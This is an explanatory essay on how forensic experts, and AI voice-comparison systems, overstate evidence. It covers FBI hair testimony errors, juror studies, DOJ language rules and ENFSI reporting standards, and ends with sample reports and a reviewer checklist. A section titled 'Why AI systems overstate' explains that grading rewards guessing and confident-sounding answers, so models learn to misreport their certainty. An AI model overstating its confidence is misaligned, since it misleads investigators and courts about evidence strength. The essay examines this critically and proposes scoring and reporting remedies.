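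Kersta and Tosi both measured error rates in experiments, but they overstated the evidence by applying those rates to conditions they had not tested. A developer makes the same mistake by quoting an audio model's accuracy on clean benchmark clips in a report on a doorbell recording.

### The FBI's review of hair testimony

Before DNA testing was common, examiners compared hairs under a microscope. They could sometimes show that a hair might have come from a particular person, but not that it had. After several wrongful convictions, the FBI agreed to review its examiners' past testimony with the Justice Department, defence lawyers and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people.

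In 2015, the FBI announced that examiners had made erroneous statements in 257 of the 268 trials (96%) in which they had used hair evidence against a defendant. A 2018 update found errors in 93% of 484 cases. The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) adds that 26 of the 28 analysts had made such errors in testimony or reports. At least 35 of the defendants in the first 268 cases had received death sentences, and the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony* reports errors in 33 of their cases.

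"Erroneous" here means that the testimony claimed more than hair comparison could support, not that the hair came from someone else or that the defendant was innocent. The review sorted the errors into three types: linking a hair to one person and no one else, giving a probability without data to support it, and using the examiner's experience as proof of accuracy. Watkins' expert, who testified before the DNA era, made the third kind of claim almost word for word.

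Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*, found that FBI examiners' erroneous statements were 86% more common in trial testimony than in written reports. A careful report therefore did not ensure careful testimony. The researchers think the most plausible explanation is pressure to convict. Testimony is also longer than a report and partly shaped by lawyers' questions, which gives an examiner more chances to overstate the evidence.

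### Why "could be" can mislead

Cole and colleagues also studied 125 people who were convicted partly on hair comparison and later exonerated. State or local examiners testified in most of these cases, and their testimony was "appropriate" by the FBI's criteria 61% of the time. They typically called the hairs "similar" or "consistent with" each other.

At the 1985 trial where Steven Avery was wrongly convicted of rape, an examiner testified that a hair from his shirt was "consistent" with the victim's. She conceded that many people's hairs are consistent with one another, that she could give no probability, and that a common source was merely "not impossible". None of this was false, but it gave the jury no way to tell how much weight to give the hair.

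Cole and colleagues conclude that cautious testimony was just as damaging as erroneous testimony, but their evidence shows only that people can be wrongly convicted even when testimony is cautious. Everyone they studied had been wrongly convicted, and cautious phrases would appear often in these cases if local examiners used them often in all cases. To compare the danger of the two kinds of testimony, we would need to know how often each was used in trials that ended correctly.

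Experiments on firearms evidence show how jurors respond to such words. In a study by Nicholas Scurich, David Faigman and Brandon Garrett, mock jurors read about an examiner who had compared bullets or cartridge cases with the defendant's gun. The ruling in *State v. Kimberley*, quoted by Stetson University (2025), gives the share who voted guilty after each conclusion.

| Examiner's conclusion | Guilty votes |
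|---|---|
| Identification | 47.3% |
| "Consistent with" | 47.6% |
| "Cannot exclude" | 32.7% |

Some judges have limited examiners to "consistent with" to get a weaker claim than an identification. In this study, the change made no difference, as the title of the researchers' journal article states (*Ineffectiveness of the "Consistent with" Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony*, Garrett, Scurich and Faigman, 2025). An earlier experiment, *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020), also found that "cannot exclude" reduced guilty votes and that cross-examining the examiner did not change the results.

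"Cannot exclude" fits a likelihood ratio of 2 as well as one of 2,000, so it is not a general solution. It led to fewer convictions, but that is an improvement only if the evidence was weak. "Could be" has the same problem, and a juror may hear it as an identification even if the expert meant it as an understatement.

### The Justice Department's rules on language

The US Justice Department has tried to prevent overstatement by restricting what its examiners may say. In September 2016, according to the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, the Attorney General's office told federal laboratories to make sure examiners stopped using the phrase "reasonable degree of scientific certainty". In 2018, the department issued rules on testimony and reports, with separate versions for different kinds of evidence. The department's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports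 for Forensic Document Examination* (2021) contains the rules for handwriting. The table pairs its main prohibitions with similar claims an AI system might make about a voice.

| What examiners may not do | A similar claim from an AI system |
|---|---|
| Attribute the writing to one person "to the exclusion of all other writers" | "This is the suspect and nobody else." |
| Call the method infallible or give it a zero error rate | "The system does not make mistakes on clear speech." |
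| Give a statistic or numerical probability without relevant data | "98% confidence", from a model that nobody has tested on such recordings |
| Use the number of past examinations as a direct measure of accuracy | "This system has compared 50 million voices." |
| Claim "100% certainty" or "reasonable scientific certainty" | "I am certain that these are the same speaker." |

The rules also require some openness about limits. An examiner who reports only "support" for a common writer must explain what prevented an identification.

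The rules' main weakness is that they still allow examiners to report an identification. An examiner may report that two documents have the same writer, which the rules define as an opinion that the probability of a different writer is "so small that it is negligible". That is a posterior probability close to zero, yet the same rules state that the conclusion does not rest on a statistically derived measurement. An examiner therefore needs data to say "99%" but can make the stronger claim, "identified", without any. If a developer only blocked an AI system from using forbidden phrases, the system could still make unsupported claims of this kind.

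The rules would also do more good if jurors noticed when an expert broke them. Cassidy Koolmees and colleagues played participants a mock trial in which the forensic expert broke between zero and five of the rules. Springer, writing for a US research centre on forensic statistics, reports that the breaches did not significantly affect how credible the expert seemed or how strong, useful or clear participants found the evidence. Participants rated the quality of the testimony lower only when the expert broke four or five rules. Springer's account is unclear about whether verdicts changed in those two groups.

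Training may help jurors notice improper claims. A related team made a video of about four and a half minutes that explains what fingerprint and footwear examiners should and should not claim. In the first test, *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors* (LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2023), people who had watched the video gave lower ratings to five improper statements and to the expert who made them. The video could have simply made them more distrustful in general, because participants rated no proper testimony.

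In the second test, participants watched a 45-minute mock trial in which the expert either followed the rules or broke three of them. ICPSR, the archive that holds the data, lists 509 people in the final sample. Those who had not seen the video rated good and bad testimony about the same, while those who had seen it rated the bad testimony and its expert lower. But *Improving Juror Assessments of Forensic Testimony and Its Effects on Decision-Making* (LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2023) reports that the video changed neither their ratings of the print evidence nor their verdicts. Special instructions from the judge had no effect.

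Jurors can therefore learn to recognise an overstated claim and still give the evidence the same weight. It is safer if lawyers and judges correct the claim before jurors hear it. *Informational Scientific Primers for Officers of the Court* (Jones, Farrell and Benson, 2025) describes 17 short primers that NIST has produced for lawyers and judges on topics such as error rates and likelihood ratios.

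### Why AI systems overstate

Common ways of grading AI systems encourage overstatement. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I can't tell". A model that can't distinguish between four sounds will average 0.25 points per question by guessing which one was played, and zero by answering "I can't tell".

Suppose a test has 100 recordings with four possible answers each. Two models answer the 60 clear recordings correctly. The other 40 contain too little information to answer, and one model guesses on them while the other declines.

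| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Ordinary score | Score if each error costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Model that declines | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The ordinary score ranks the guessing model first, even though it gave 30 wrong answers and the other model gave none. A developer who uses this score to choose between versions will keep the one that guesses. Training that rewards only right answers also pushes the model towards guessing. If the reward comes from people's ratings and they prefer confident replies, training will favour those replies too.

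A grader can remove the incentive by choosing a penalty for errors. To make answering worthwhile only when the model's probability of being right is above some threshold *t*, the penalty should be:

penalty for a wrong answer = t ÷ (1 − t)

For a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer should lose nine points. At 80% confidence, answering would lose one point on average (0.8 − 9 × 0.2), so declining is better. At 95% confidence, answering would gain half a point on average. The threshold should depend on how the answer will be used. An investigator looking for leads may want answers at a much lower threshold than a court would.

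The training experiments described earlier support this explanation. Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a text model with a reward that removed most of its strong overconfidence, so the overconfidence had causes that training could change. But a new reward may not be enough for models that rarely state low confidence, as Wang and colleagues (2026) found, and the effect on audio could differ.

An easier partial remedy may be to tell the system that it can reject all the listed answers, which helped every audio model in Kuan and Lee's test (2026). A yes-or-no question such as "Is this the suspect?" leaves no room for the answer "I can't tell from the recording".

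The interface can then omit any uncertainty that remains. Suppose a system calculates a likelihood ratio of 60, with a range, and warns about wind noise, but the investigator's screen has space only for "Match". The investigator writes "voice ID positive" in the case log. Although nobody has lied, a prosecutor who reads the log months later sees an outright identification instead of a moderate likelihood ratio. The difference between FBI examiners' reports and their testimony shows that claims can also grow stronger when people retell them.

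A designer can make this less likely by putting the ratio and both hypotheses in one sentence, so anyone who copies the result also copies the comparison. The software should also include the limits with every exported result, instead of keeping them on a separate page.

### What standards require a report to contain

The Justice Department's rules mostly list what an examiner must leave out of a report. The ENFSI guideline instead requires a report to have four qualities, according to Biedermann's *Guidance documents for evaluative reporting in forensic science*: balance, logic, robustness and transparency.

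To be balanced, the report has to evaluate the findings under at least two competing hypotheses. A report that considers only whether the suspect is the speaker is not balanced, however careful its wording. To be logical, the report has to give the probability of the findings if each hypothesis is true, not the probability of the hypotheses. It is robust if its conclusion can withstand questioning, and transparent if a reader can follow how the expert reached that conclusion. Under the guideline, the expert can base the probabilities on publications, databases, experiments and even training and experience, but that knowledge should be available for auditing and disclosure.

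An AI developer could meet the first two requirements by changing a template, but the other two require test data and records that many products don't have. A language model's account of how it compared two voices, however fluent, is an audit trail only if it matches what the system did.

The guideline covers only evaluative reports for court, not the investigative reports where many AI answers will first appear. The international standard, ISO 21043, is broader, and its fifth part covers reporting. Following ENFSI's four requirements in investigative reports too would be sensible, because these reports may end up in the trial file.

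A voice report should also describe the length of the speech, background noise, echo, distance from the microphone, transmission channel and file compression, which Morrison and Enzinger list as factors that make casework difficult. It should cover these for both recordings, so that a reader can see any mismatch.

### Three reports on the doorbell recording

Suppose a developer has tested a voice-comparison system on recordings like the one from the doorbell, and it gives a likelihood ratio of 60 for the suspect. All the figures below are invented. An overstated report might read:

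> Voice identified as the suspect. 98% confidence.

The 98% figure is correct only if the odds that the suspect was the speaker were even before the comparison, in which case a ratio of 60 gives a probability of 60/61. The report does not mention those prior odds. If the suspect was one of 100 equally likely men, the correct probability is about 38%. The word "identified" adds to the overstatement because it implies that the question is settled.

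An understated report might read:

> The suspect could be the speaker. The recording is short and noisy, so no firm conclusion is possible.

Both sentences are true, but they would also be true if the ratio were 2 or the evidence slightly favoured another speaker. An investigator might drop a useful lead, and a juror might take "could be" as a match.

A supported report takes more space:

> We compared the man's voice in the doorbell recording with the suspect's voice in his police interview. The voice evidence is about 60 times more probable if the suspect is the speaker than if the speaker is another local man with a similar accent. The Forensic Science Regulator's phrase for ratios from 10 to 100 is "more probable". The odds that the suspect is the speaker also depend on the other evidence, so this ratio does not mean that they are 60 to 1. If he was one of ten equally likely men before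 this comparison, the probability that he is the speaker is now about 87%; if he was one of 100, it is about 38%. We tested the system on 400 local men whose voices were not used to build it. Each man spoke for four seconds near a similar doorbell, in wind and traffic, and gave an interview on another day. Scores like this one occurred in 48 of 400 same-speaker pairs (12%) and 20 of 10,000 different-speaker pairs (0.2%). When we repeated the calculation with different samples of these men, the ratio ranged from 35 to 100. The suspect's interview recording is clear, but the doorbell recording has only four seconds of speech, with wind throughout and a lorry passing during the last second, and the camera compressed the file. The test recordings had similar noise and compression. The ratio does not apply if the other possible speaker is a close relative of the suspect, someone imitating him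 or a synthetic copy of his voice. The system received only the two recordings and information about how they were made. The original files, the software version and settings, and the full test results are available for inspection.

A reader can check the ratio by dividing 12% by 0.2%. The report gives a range because only 20 different-speaker pairs had scores like this one, and a few more or fewer would have changed the ratio noticeably. It also gives the number of men because the 10,000 pairs reuse the same 400 voices.

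The second paragraph addresses the prosecutor's fallacy with examples in which the fallacy gives a wrong answer. This is only a precaution, because Thompson, Grady and Morrison found no convincing evidence in their experiment that explaining likelihood ratios improved people's understanding, and nobody has tested this wording.

The full report is also too long for some uses. An investigator choosing which lead to follow first may need only the first two paragraphs and the warning about relatives, with the rest a click away, but a court needs all of it. Neither version should cover what the man said or what caused the bang, because the voice test doesn't show how well the system answers those questions.

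### A checklist for reviewers

A supervisor, prosecutor or defence lawyer who receives such a report can ask:

- Which two hypotheses does the report compare, and does the second include the people who could realistically have been the speaker?
- Does the stated strength describe the evidence, or has it become a probability that the suspect is the speaker? If it has, who chose the prior odds?
- Did the test use similar speakers and similar recordings, including the mismatch between them?
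- How many different speakers were in the test, and does the ratio fall within the range that the test supports?
- What did the system receive besides the recordings?
- Would someone who copied only the main sentence still pass on an accurate claim?
- Can another expert examine the original recordings, the software version and the test results?

The system should decline to give a ratio if:

- no test covers recordings like these or the relevant group of speakers
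- the recording has less usable speech than a minimum set in advance
- tests under these conditions show that its ratios are badly calibrated
- the question needs information that the recording does not contain.

Before an AI system compares two voices, it should decide whether the recordings are reliable enough to report a result. If someone can withhold a result after seeing it, they may keep the likelihood ratios that incriminate the suspect and call the others unreliable.

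Declining to compare voices is also different from reporting a ratio close to 1. A ratio of 1 means the voice evidence supports neither hypothesis, while declining means nobody knows how strong the evidence is. For an untested doorbell recording, the system could write: "We have not compared these voices, because we have not tested the system on four seconds of speech in wind. The lack of a comparison favours neither the suspect nor anyone else."
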